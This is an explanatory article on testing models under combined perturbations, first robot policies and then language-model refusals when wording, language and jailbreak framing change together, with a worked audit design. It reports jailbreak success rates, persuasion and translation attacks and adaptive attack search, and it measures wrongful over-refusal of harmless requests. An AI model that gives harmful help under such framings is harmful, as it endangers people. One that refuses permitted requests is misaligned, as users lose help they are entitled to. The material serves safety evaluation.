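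OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA do not choose movements at random, yet the outcome changed in more than a quarter of their cases in the results above. Some of these may have been borderline cases, where any small difference in the arm's path could change the result. When the researchers counted only starts that succeeded without perturbations, the rates hardly changed in almost all conditions, so not many starts were too hard to begin with.

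To measure the effect of chance, a tester could repeat each separate test from the same start and count how often the result changes. The published comparison gives overall rates, not results for individual starts.

### Robots that ignore the instruction

The six-way test includes paraphrase but does not show how much the rewording contributes. Other experiments suggest that it often adds little. Fei and colleagues used a language model to rewrite LIBERO instructions, for example by adding irrelevant remarks or replacing "plate" with a description of what a plate is for. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5%, a much smaller drop than changes to the camera or the robot's starting pose caused.

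They then removed the instruction entirely. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks that vary the objects, and its success dropped sharply only on the long tasks. When they kept the scene but asked for a different object, success fell almost to zero. When told to pick up the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in the original task.

A policy that ignores its instruction gives the same output for every paraphrase, whatever else has changed, so it meets the strict condition under which separate tests are enough. But it is robust to rewording only because it doesn't follow instructions. To distinguish it from a policy that follows paraphrased instructions, a tester also has to change the goal and check that the robot's behaviour changes with it.

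*LIBERO-Pro2.0* allows a rough check of what rewording adds to physical changes. It tested five policies with similar-looking objects on the table and a target that moved as the robot approached, then with the same two changes plus a reworded instruction.

| Policy | Two physical changes | The same with rewording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| π0.5 | 56.3 | 56.7 |
| Anchor-Align | 14.6 | 14.6 |
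| FastWAM | 15.8 | 14.6 |
| Cosmos Policy | 21.7 | 24.6 |

Rewording the instructions changed success by at most 2.9 points. This doesn't show whether the policies followed the new wording or ignored it. The result also doesn't hold for every policy, since PredVLA fails when only the instruction is paraphrased.

### Which pairs do extra harm?

Sawada and Kasahara's combined runs include all six changes, so we can't tell from them which two or three caused a particular failure. Testing all 15 pairs on the same 400 cases would take 6,000 more runs for each policy and severity. It would take fewer runs to repeat only the emergent failures, six times each, leaving out a different change each time. For VLA-JEPA at mild severity, that would take 234 runs.

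Fei and colleagues tested 15 pairs of changes, but on only one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, and without matching individual cases. They drew the pairs from six types of change (object layout, background, lighting, camera, starting pose and image noise) and did 2,000 runs for each change and each pair. They left out language because they considered its scores deceptive.

The success rate without perturbations was 97.1%. The benchmark for each pair of perturbations was the product of their separate success rates divided by the unperturbed rate. All 15 pairs fell below their benchmarks, by 3.4 to 12.9 percentage points, and the shortfall was statistically significant for 12 of them. The paper concludes that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable".

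That conclusion assumes that success rates should multiply. A stricter comparison sets success under the pair against the smallest share of cases that could pass both separate tests, which is the sum of the two success rates minus 100%. If success under the pair is below that share, some failures must be emergent, provided that the single and paired runs drew their starts and settings in the same way. The table compares five of the pairs.

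| Pair | First alone | Second alone | Benchmark | Smallest share passing both | Success with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, camera | 85.8 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 43.1 | 37.7 |
| Background, noise | 85.8 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 57.3 | 51.1 |
| Starting pose, noise | 39.1 | 71.5 | 28.8 | 10.6 | 22.2 |
| Layout, lighting | 71.8 | 82.1 | 60.7 | 53.9 | 57.2 |
| Lighting, starting pose | 82.1 | 39.1 | 33.1 | 21.2 | 29.7 |

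Only two of the 15 pairs fell clearly below the smallest possible share. Emergent failures made up at least 5% of runs with a changed background and camera, and at least 6% of runs with a changed background and noisy images. Both pairs include the background, which looked the least harmful of the six changes when tested alone. An auditor who left harmless-looking changes out of the combined tests to save time would have missed these failures.

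For the other pairs, the separate changes could explain all the failures if they affected different cases. Emergent failures may still have occurred, but finding them would require matched runs.

### Collapses and mild combinations

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports larger drops in success. It tested five policies on ten pairs and ten triples of changes, some present from the start and others introduced while the robot was moving. The three combinations that change the fit between an object and its container also include other changes. One adds a new object colour, another delays the arm and gripper by different amounts, and the third adds both this delay and a new table texture. Every policy's success rate was between 9.2% and 12.9% on these three combinations, compared with 69.6% to 99.2% when the changes were made separately.

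Many other combinations did far less harm. The table shows the results for π0.5, using the same lower limit as before, extended to three changes where needed.

| Combination | Success with each alone | Smallest share passing all | Success together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container fit, object colour | 70.0, 92.5 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| Container fit, arm and gripper delays | 70.0, 83.8 | 53.8 | 12.1 |
| Container fit, table texture, arm and gripper delays | 70.0, 94.2, 83.8 | 48.0 | 12.9 |
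| Dropped object, restated instruction | 65.3, 94.2 | 59.5 | 17.5 |
| Degraded images, reworded instruction | 91.7, 93.3 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Object size, table texture | 80.8, 94.2 | 75.0 | 80.8 |
| Object colour, table texture, lighting | 92.5, 94.2, 92.1 | 78.8 | 86.7 |

The benchmark compares the success rate under each combination of changes with the rate under its most harmful single change, but a lower rate under the combination does not prove that the changes interact. With degraded images and a reworded instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 86.3% of runs, 5.4 points less than with degraded images alone. If each change alone caused failures in different runs, 85.0% of runs would succeed under both changes tested separately. The combined result is slightly higher, so the separate failures are enough to explain it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also notes that a success rate below that of the most harmful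 change may come from independent failures adding up.

In the first four rows, success under the combined changes is far below the smallest share that could pass every separate test, so adding up the separate failures can't explain it. Several results suggest that the changes were not equally severe alone and in combination, which could explain the gap.

Scores with the container change hardly varied with what accompanied it. If the extra harm came from an interaction with colour or with delays, one would expect them to vary more. A simpler explanation would be that the container change was harder in the combined scenes.

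The results for dropped objects are similar. In this test, the simulator takes an object the robot is carrying and puts it down somewhere within reach. π0.5 recovered in 65.3% of runs with this change alone, but no policy recovered in more than 22.9% of runs in any of the six combinations that included it. The restated instruction in the fourth row may therefore have had little to do with the lower recovery rate.

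Other results show the opposite. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 38.3% of runs when only the camera moved, but in 81.3% when similar-looking objects and a new table texture were added as well. The extra objects and new texture are unlikely to have helped that much, so the camera probably moved less, or in a less harmful direction, in the combined runs.

These scores are valid for the scenes tested, and they show that a policy that scores well on each change separately can fail badly in a scene with several changes, but not how much of the failure comes from combining them. Sawada and Kasahara avoided this problem by keeping every setting the same in the single and combined runs, and their net changes were much smaller.

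### Harder combinations and training on them

Benchmarks increasingly include a condition that applies all perturbations at once. *Colosseum V2* (2026) has 19 perturbations, including paraphrase, and an "All" condition. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies 22 perturbations at three severities to the LIBERO tasks and averages the results within each domain, such as vision or action. Neither an overall combined score nor an average over separate tests shows which failures are emergent. Identifying those requires linking the runs that begin from the same start.

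Xiao and colleagues measured how strongly two policies reacted to each physical change, then selected combinations that lowered both policies' performance without reducing both to zero. On average, 12 policies kept 16.5% of their unperturbed performance with two changes, 8.5% with four and 2.9% with eight. The researchers describe this as a fall from one category of perturbation to three, but the number of changes also rose, so the categories may not be the reason. The figures do not describe typical combinations, because the researchers chose harmful ones.

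Their training experiment gives some evidence that training on single changes is not enough. They trained π0.5 on successful runs under variations of the four-change combination, and its robustness score on unseen scenes with that combination rose by 31.8 points. Training on the single-change data published by Fei and colleagues raised it by 10.9 points, although that dataset contains more runs. But the comparison favours the combined data, because it included random errors in the robot's movements, which were also part of the test, and the single-change data did not. A fairer test would use the same four changes in both datasets, separately in one and together in the other.

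All of these results come from simulation, and Sawada and Kasahara tested only one type of robot arm. They also chose the setting on each axis independently of the others, whereas a knock that moves a real camera may also move objects on the table. The rates therefore show how these policies handle the tested combinations, but can't be used to estimate how often a robot would fail in a kitchen or a factory.

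## Refusals when wording, language and framing all change

Users can reword a harmful request, translate it into another language, or frame it with a role-play or a claim of professional authority. A language model trained to decline harmful requests should still decline if the purpose is still harmful, so testers can treat wording, language and framing as three perturbation axes. A prompt that gets past a model's safety training is called a jailbreak.

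If changes in wording, language and framing are each either present or absent, a request has eight versions. Testing one change at a time covers the original and the three versions with a single change. It leaves out the three versions with two changes and the one with all three, so it can't reveal failures that occur only when changes are combined.

### Refusal rate and wrongful refusal

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. It should be high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Declining a harmless request is a wrongful refusal, often called over-refusal. Testers have to measure both rates, because a model that declined everything would score perfectly on harmful requests. *PowerBench* (2026) notes that in earlier benchmarks, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic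 found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

Translation can change both how often a model gives unsafe answers to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested matched harmful and harmless requests in up to 60 languages. In English, Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers to 11.9% of harmful requests in one test set and refused 1.3% of the harmless ones. In Dutch, the figures were 1.2% and 50.2%. Testing only harmful requests would make the model look safer in Dutch without revealing the increase in wrongful refusals. Olmo-3.1-32B changed in the opposite direction in Swahili, with unsafe answers rising from 4.1% to 19.1% and wrongful refusals falling from 7.5% to 0.1%.

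Some of these refusals may have been justified, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in a sample, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones.

Benchmarks also define refusal differently. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts any response that gives no substantial help as a refusal, even nonsense. *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions, counts only explicit refusals that provide no useful information. Under the first definition, a model can look safe because it can't parse the prompt. Mistral 7B helped with 67% of the harmful requests in English but only 9% in Malayalam, a language it handles poorly. If a harmful request were both framed persuasively and translated into such a language, the model could be scored as refusing only because it couldn't parse the request.

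### Tests that change one thing at a time

SORRY-Bench contains 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. Xie and colleagues rewrote each one in 20 ways, one change at a time, including different writing styles, persuasion techniques, encodings and translation into five other languages. GPT-4o helped with 30% of the original requests. Persuasion raised that share by 52 to 65 percentage points, while translation changed it by at most 4.

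The rates for single changes don't predict the rate for a combination. Gemma 7B helped with 18% of the original requests, 85% when they used one persuasion technique and 78% when they were in Marathi. Adding both increases to the original rate would give 145%, which is impossible.

Later tests have mostly applied these changes separately. *PsychoSafe* (2026) applied the SORRY-Bench variations to the newer model Qwen3.5-27B and found that persuasion was the most effective of the four groups. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared refusals in English and Somali. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested South Asian languages and found that Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused 2% of medical questions in Zulu and none in English, while GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across nine languages.

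Developers report their own tests in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety. In Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, adding safety instructions to the system prompt, the text an operator places before a conversation, improved the handling of harmful requests in both single requests and longer conversations. This comparison varies the safety instructions and the conversation length, but not the wording, language or framing of the requests.

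### Wording and language together

To vary wording and language together, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the harmful phrases in each request with placeholders, translated the template, and filled it with harmful or harmless details in the new language. They also made two paraphrases of each template in every language. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the paraphrases produced unsafe answers than the main template did. The requests come from WildGuard, a collection of harmful prompts. The averages weight the 43 other languages equally.

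| Model | English | Average of other languages | Range in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 to +0.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.1 | +1.1 | −0.2 to +3.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.2 | +2.0 | −0.7 to +6.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.6 | +0.8 | −5.1 to +5.3 |
| Apertus-70B | +1.6 | +4.0 | +0.1 to +12.2 |

Olmo's largest increase was in Swahili. If the three templates contributed equally to its overall rates, it gave unsafe answers to about 4.0% of English requests with the main template, 4.2% with English paraphrases, and 14.6% with the main Swahili template. Adding the separate effects of paraphrase and translation predicts 14.8% for Swahili paraphrases, but the rate was about 21.4%. Paraphrasing raised Llama's rate of unsafe answers more in English than it did on average in the other languages.

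For Olmo, Swahili is the most extreme of 43 languages, so chance may have enlarged the effect. Each language also had its own paraphrases, so the wording changes differed between languages. Apertus-70B's range is less reliable because the model gave few usable responses in some languages.

Paraphrasing did not increase unsafe answers on another set of requests, from HarmBench. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest this is because HarmBench requests are direct, whereas WildGuard requests often have an adversarial framing that a paraphrase can alter. If so, wording and framing interact, but other differences between the two sets could also explain the result.

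Neuwinger and colleagues also replaced generic details with local ones, such as groups or events from the relevant culture. In a test of two models in 12 languages, this barely changed the rate of unsafe answers when the rest of the wording stayed fixed. But of the requests that produced unsafe answers with at least one kind of detail, fewer than half did so with both. They conclude that local details reveal failures that translation alone would miss. However, most unsafe answers came from templates that produced them with some details but not others, so swapping one set of generic details for another might have changed which requests failed just as much.

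A tester can also translate only part of a request. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) separately varied the language of the words asking for help and of the words describing the harmful act. Using English, Chinese and Spanish for each part gave nine versions of each request. Translating one part instead of the other changed the refusal rate by less than 2 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, but by 13.7 points for Mistral Small 4 in Spanish. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, three of the four differences were about 5 points, but none was significant after correction for multiple tests.

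The analysis included a request only if all nine versions passed the automatic checks. This left 190 of the 300 sampled requests, and only 3 of the 20 about chemical or biological harm, mainly because the checking model often returned no verdict on requests of that type. Testing every combination can therefore remove the requests that matter most to a safety audit. If each version had an independent 2% chance of exclusion, requiring all nine to pass would remove about 17% of requests.

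### Adding a frame

Neuwinger and colleagues also put harmful and harmless requests, translated and with local details, into existing jailbreak frames. The table shows percentages averaged over languages. The framed figures come from a sample of 300 requests per language, and the unframed ones from larger sets.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no frame | Unsafe answers, frame | Wrongful refusals, no frame | Wrongful refusals, frame |
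|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.1 | under 0.1 | 3.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 31.8 | 56.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 11.9 | 16.6 | 4.6 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.6 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 26.6 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.8 | 24.6 | 25.1 | 8.7 |

Qwen and GPT-OSS kept refusing harmful requests when the framing changed, but they also refused many more harmless ones. Apertus refused fewer requests of both kinds, while Llama answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones.

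The Apertus result would worry an auditor. The model gave no unsafe answers to the original English requests and answered only 1.9% of the translated ones unsafely, but it gave unsafe answers to 24.6% of the translated requests with local details and a frame. The researchers did not test the frame on harmful requests in English, so the failures may come from the frame alone, not from its combination with translation.

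A smaller test used the same 200 requests with and without a frame, and tried ten frames on each. On average, frames raised the rate of unsafe answers from 8.0% to 26.1% for Apertus-8B and from 8.0% to 19.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, with no clear change for Olmo-3-7B or Qwen3.5-9B. But Olmo answered 51.8% of the requests unsafely under at least one of the ten frames, compared with 17.1% under the first frame alone. Different frames worked on different requests, so the average is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can try several.

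Some of that rise may come from scoring errors. A language model judged which answers were unsafe. If it wrongly flagged 2% of safe answers at random, 18% of requests would get at least one false alarm in ten attempts.

Training on combinations helped, as it did with images. After further training on data that included translations, paraphrases and frames, Apertus-8B's unsafe answers to framed requests fell from 31.8% to 0.9%. Its wrongful refusals of framed requests rose from 5.3% to 20.5%, but a second stage of training, which rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests, reduced them to 8.5%. The trained models also became safer in 16 languages absent from the training data. Because that data included jailbreak frames, the results may not extend to unfamiliar frames. The training also lowered Apertus-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 63.3% to 51.4%.

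### A joint test by government institutes

Government AI safety institutes and related offices from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that on average 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreak prompts, where the share of acceptable answers fell to about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model.

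The test varied both language and framing, but the jailbreak prompts also contained different requests from the other prompts, so the lower scores could come from the requests themselves. The institutes did not vary the wording.

Human reviewers made the final decision on whether an answer was acceptable, so the reported rates don't depend on the automated judge. The judge disagreed with them on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, often because it accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Jailbreak prompts produced the most disagreements in every non-English language in which the institutes used them, while privacy questions produced the most in English. This may be partly because there were more jailbreak prompts than prompts in any other category. Still, an audit that relied on this judge could have been least accurate for prompts that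 were both translated and framed.

### How judge errors create or hide interactions

A judge that reads a language poorly may miss harmful details in an answer, or count a refusal as help because it repeats the request. These errors can make a combination of changes look safer or less safe than it is. The table gives invented percentages of unsafe answers. The last column is the rise that framing causes in translated requests minus the rise it causes in English.

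| Case | English | English, framed | Translated | Translated, framed | Extra harm from combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add: true rates | 5 | 25 | 15 | 35 | 0 |
| Judge misses half the unsafe translated answers | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 17.5 | −10 |
| Combination does extra harm: true rates | 5 | 25 | 10 | 50 | +20 |
| Judge misses half the unsafe translated answers | 5 | 25 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| No change has any effect: true rates | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
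| Judge flags a fifth of safe answers to translated, framed requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 24 | +19 |

In the first pair of rows, the judge makes the combination look less harmful than it is. In the second, it hides a real interaction and makes translation look harmless. In the third, it makes an interaction appear where none exists.

Neuwinger and colleagues had two other judges rescore 5,000 of their responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. On unsafe answers, one judge's agreement with the original judge fell from 0.53 in English to 0.31 in languages with little training data, and the other's fell from 0.59 to 0.42. For Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench, translation raised the rate of unsafe answers by 5.7, 8.8 or 10.5 points, depending on the judge.

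Agreement on wrongful refusals was much higher, at 0.90. Zhou and colleagues also found that automated judges matched human labels better on refusals than on unsafe answers. Refusal rates may therefore be the more reliable way to look for interactions, provided testers also report how many answers are unsafe.

How much judges disagree depends on the attack and the model as well as the language. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two common judges on more than five million responses. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and 24 across models. They also note that most judges are trained mainly on English text, and they recommend using several judges and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence.

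### Small samples and inconsistent set-ups

Many safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, Beyer and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. An interaction is harder to measure because it combines several such rates. With 150 separate prompts in each condition and rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 points for the interaction of two changes and about 23 points for the interaction of all three, which compares eight rates. The paraphrase effects in the table above were mostly below five points, much smaller than these margins, although using the same requests in every condition usually narrows the margins.

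Small differences in set-up can also produce large differences in results. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on one model with several reasonable configurations. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85% with a system message and was 47% without one. If a tester used a system message only when testing the combined changes, its effect could be mistaken for an interaction between those changes.

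The limit on answer length can also matter. When Zhou and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), 10% were cut off, and this share varied by 6.8 percentage points across the language versions. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens largely removed the problem.

Zhou's and Neuwinger's groups both tested models set to always choose the most likely next token. Deployed chatbots often choose tokens partly at random, so a model that refused a request in these tests may sometimes answer it when deployed.

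### How much is known about all three changes?

There is little direct evidence on current models. The closest comes from Neuwinger and colleagues, whose framed requests combine translation and framing with some rewording around the local details. Several recent open models fail often under such combinations, while others rarely do. But the study can't show how many of these failures are emergent, because it reports no results for framed harmful requests in English and does not separate the effect of wording within the frames. None of the other tests in this section compares all eight versions of the same requests either.

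There is more evidence on pairs. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested ordered pairs of prompt transformations. They found that most pairs did no better than the stronger transformation alone, that a few did better, and that the results differed by model.

Results from older models can show that an interaction is possible and help testers find weaknesses in their methods, but they don't reliably predict how a current model will behave. Even models tested together in 2024 responded to the same change in opposite ways. In SORRY-Bench, translation into Malayalam raised the rate of harmful help by 55 points for Gemma 7B but lowered it by 58 for Mistral 7B and by 4 for GPT-4o. Some newer models fail much less often, but Qwen3.5-27B's failure rate of under 0.1% applies only to a fixed set of frames, and an attacker can look for others.

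A deployed system may also include safeguards outside the model. Anthropic runs Claude Fable 5.1 with separate classifiers that block some cybersecurity requests, including some harmless ones. A classifier may still block a combined perturbation that gets past the model, so testing the model alone can overstate how often the system answers unsafely and understate how often it refuses harmless requests.

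## A worked safety audit that tests combinations

As an illustration, suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model keeps refusing 200 harmful requests when their wording, language and framing change. The audit and its results are invented. The auditor uses:

- four wordings: original, paraphrase, slang, typos
- six languages: English, Spanish, Polish, Hindi, Swahili, Japanese
- five framings: none, professional claim, school exercise, role-play, short story.

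Each list starts with the unmodified form. A cell combines one choice from each list, such as a paraphrased request in Polish with a role-play frame.

There are 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 cells. Changing one thing at a time uses 13 of them: the original, three other wordings, five other languages and four frames. A middle option is to choose cells so that every pair of values, such as slang with Hindi, occurs in at least one cell. This takes at least 30 cells, because there are 30 pairs of language and framing and each cell contains only one.

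Thirty cells are also enough. Number the entries in each list from zero and choose the wording by the rule

wording = (language + framing) modulo 4,

which means the remainder after dividing the sum by 4. The table shows the wording for each language and framing.

| | None (0) | Professional claim (1) | School exercise (2) | Role-play (3) | Short story (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (0) | original | paraphrase | slang | typos | original |
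| Spanish (1) | paraphrase | slang | typos | original | paraphrase |
| Polish (2) | slang | typos | original | paraphrase | slang |
| Hindi (3) | typos | original | paraphrase | slang | typos |
| Swahili (4) | original | paraphrase | slang | typos | original |
| Japanese (5) | paraphrase | slang | typos | original | paraphrase |

Every row and every column contains all four wordings, so each wording occurs with every language and every framing.

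| Design | Cells | Runs with 200 requests | Pairs of changes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 13 | 2,600 | 0 of 47 |
| Every pair of values | 30 | 6,000 | 47 of 47 |
| Full crossing | 120 | 24,000 | 47 of 47 |

Adding 200 matched harmless requests, to measure wrongful refusals, would double the number of runs.

### Covering arrays and software faults

A set of tests that includes every pair of values is a covering array of strength two. One of strength three includes every combination of three values, and so on. The more settings there are, the more tests this saves compared with testing every full combination. A device with 20 inputs and ten values for each has 10²⁰ possible combinations, but one tool covers all the pairs in 180 tests.

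That example comes from *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004), a study of how many conditions have to occur together to trigger a software failure. Of 342 medical device recall reports, 109 had enough detail to tell. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of those 109 faults, and the most complex one needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of documented failures, and none needed more than six. In 329 error reports from a NASA data system, 67% of failures needed one condition, 93% at most two and 98% at most three.

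Testing pairs was less effective for the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It detected over 80% of the bugs in two categories but only about half of those in the engine and the interface.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls the general pattern the interaction rule. It recommends testing all combinations of four to six values for strong assurance, but says this does not guarantee finding every defect. Another NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

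### Does the pattern carry over to AI models?

A neural network's failures may depend on more conditions at once than software faults do. A typical software fault is a mistake in one branch of the code, which runs whenever a few conditions hold, regardless of the other inputs. A neural network's output can depend on the whole input at once. Suppose each of ten small changes subtracts 0.15 from the toy score, which starts at 1.0 and passes at 0 or above. Any six changes leave a score of 0.1, which passes, but any seven bring it to −0.05, which fails. This failure needs seven conditions, and Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) had not yet seen a software fault that needed so many.

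Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also limit their argument to software whose inputs take a few discrete values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Language models fit these conditions poorly, because "paraphrase" is one value in the audit but covers countless possible texts, and a conversation is a sequence of events.

Researchers have begun to try the method on AI models, for example in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues). The most informative results come from *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026), which tests models that answer questions about pictures. *M3-Test* combined five types of image change, such as blur, with five types of text edit, such as typos, each at four strengths. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly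 both in their original form and under each of the 40 single changes. It failed 28.7% of those 540 under at least one combination, although only 0.5% of the combined runs failed. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 25.8% of 658 questions and 0.4% of runs.

Wan and Wang also compared methods of choosing 25 combinations per question. The table shows the percentage of these vulnerable questions that each method found.

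| Choice of 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43 | 44 |
| Covering array of pairs | 53 | 57 |
| Strongest changes first | 65 | 68 |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80 | 80 |

The arrays had four factors: the type and strength of the image change, and the type and strength of the text edit. If particular settings of two factors had always been enough to trigger a failure, regardless of the other two, every array would have found every vulnerable question. So for at least 43% of the vulnerable questions, no two settings were enough. Covering pairs worked better than choosing combinations at random, but the interaction rule did not hold.

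Average accuracy is easier to predict from pairs. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) ran every test with one or two perturbations, then trained a statistical model to predict accuracy under three or four. On four image tasks and one text task, the error in average accuracy was under 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer runs. In the invented audit, this approach would mean running the 60 cells with at most two changes and predicting the other 60. The perturbations in *TestifAI* had graded severities, which help a model interpolate, but the audit's languages and framings have no such order. For combinations of three severe perturbations, the error in *TestifAI* reached 11 percentage points, which is too large for an audit that needs to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 5% one.

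*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed designs with an adaptive search for testing the safety of language models. It varied the topic, style and perturbations of harmful prompts to six models. A fixed design based on combinations of four features found about as many failures as random testing. The adaptive search, which recombined features of the prompts that had drawn the least safe answers, found failures at an average of 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative. Some of this advantage may not be real, because GPT-4o-mini both guided the search and judged the final results, so the search could have favored prompts whose answers GPT-4o-mini wrongly rates as unsafe.

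### Counting failures on the same requests

The auditor should use the same 200 requests in every cell. Take the combination of paraphrase, Polish and role-play. Each request has eight versions, from the original to the one with all three changes. Suppose the results are:

| Requests | Versions the model answered | Result with all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| 176 | none | refused, as in every other version |
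| 9 | Polish with role-play, and all three changes | emergent failure |
| 3 | all three changes only | emergent failure |
| 2 | paraphrase with role-play only | refused, as under each single change |
| 6 | Polish only | compensated success |
| 4 | every version with role-play | failure already visible in a single-axis test |

The model refused all 200 requests when only the wording changed, 194 when only the language changed to Polish, and 196 when only role-play was added. It refused 190 of the requests in all three of these tests, and 184 when the three changes were combined. The difference of six is the 12 emergent failures (requests refused under each change alone but not under the combination) minus the six compensated successes (requests refused under the combination but not under every change alone). Sawada and Kasahara used the same calculation for robots. If each test had used different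 requests, the auditor would see the four refusal rates but could not identify the 12 emergent failures.

Of these eight versions, the 30-cell design includes only the original and the one with all three changes. It would reveal 16 failures, but not that four of them also occur with role-play alone. Adding the ten single-change cells that the design lacks would reveal this and bring the total to 40 cells and 8,000 runs.

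The 30-cell design would also miss the two requests that the model answered when they were paraphrased and framed as role-play in English. The design's only cell that combines paraphrase with role-play is in Polish, and the model refused both requests there. A covering array includes every pair of changes, but another change in the same cell can hide a failure that the full crossing would find.

### What no failures in 200 requests shows

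Suppose instead that the model refuses all 200 requests in a cell. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is 1.49%, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5%. The two-sided interval that Beyer and colleagues use gives a slightly higher limit, 1.8%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 requests without a failure.

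Testing more cells does not lower this bound. If the model refuses all 200 requests in all 120 cells, the auditor has 24,000 refusals but still only 200 independent requests. However, the bound then covers all the cells together, so at most about 1.5% of such requests would get an answer in any of the 120 cells, with one run in each.

"Such requests" means requests sampled the same way. If the auditor picked the 200 requests by hand from a benchmark, the bound is weak evidence about the requests users will make.

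A single run can also miss a failure. If a model answers a particular harmful request in 5% of attempts, five runs will all end in refusal 77% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer. Such rare failures still matter because a user can repeat the request. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) found that some safety prompts with no failures in five runs failed when the model ran them more often, and that features of the prompts helped to predict which ones. Retesting the 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk found 25.4% of the hidden failures for a Qwen model and 18.7% for a Gemma model, compared with an expected 10% for prompts chosen at random.

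Repeating every cell five times would raise the full crossing to 120,000 runs. Repeating all the failures and an equal number of refusals would take fewer runs. Repeating only the failures would remove some false alarms but reveal no missed failures. When Wan and Wang repeated both failures and passes, about 90% of the failures recurred and fewer than 1% of the passes became failures.

### Choosing the combinations

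To estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure, the auditor should weight each cell by how often it occurs. An unweighted average over the 120 cells gives Swahili slang inside a short story, which is probably rare, the same weight as typos in English, which are common.

An adversary can choose whichever cell works, so the relevant figure is the share of requests that the model answers in at least one cell. Even this underestimates the risk if the attacker can invent new frames. An adaptive search like the one in *STELLAR* tests that risk better than any fixed list, although its failure rate doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use.

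Testing only the strongest changes can miss failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 strongest combinations in *M3-Test*, the two Qwen models still failed 14.1% and 11.4% under some other combination. Edits were placed at random separately for each strength, so a mild version was not just a weaker copy of the strong one. An auditor with money for extra runs might therefore do better to add a second paraphrase than a more extreme one.

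Testing the changes in every order would increase the number of cells from 120 to 467, or 93,400 runs, so most audits will have to fix one order and report it. For example, the auditor could write the frame around the request, translate the result, and add any typos last.

Someone also has to check that the altered request is still harmful and that the model really helped. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) applied edits such as paraphrase and word substitution, often several in a row, to 97 harmful requests. They sent the 1,836 resulting requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Automated judges reported 312 cases in which a model refused the original but answered the altered version. Human reviewers confirmed that the request had kept its harmful intent and that the answer complied with it in only 19 of these cases. They did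 not check the apparent refusals in the same way, so the judges may also have missed some failures.

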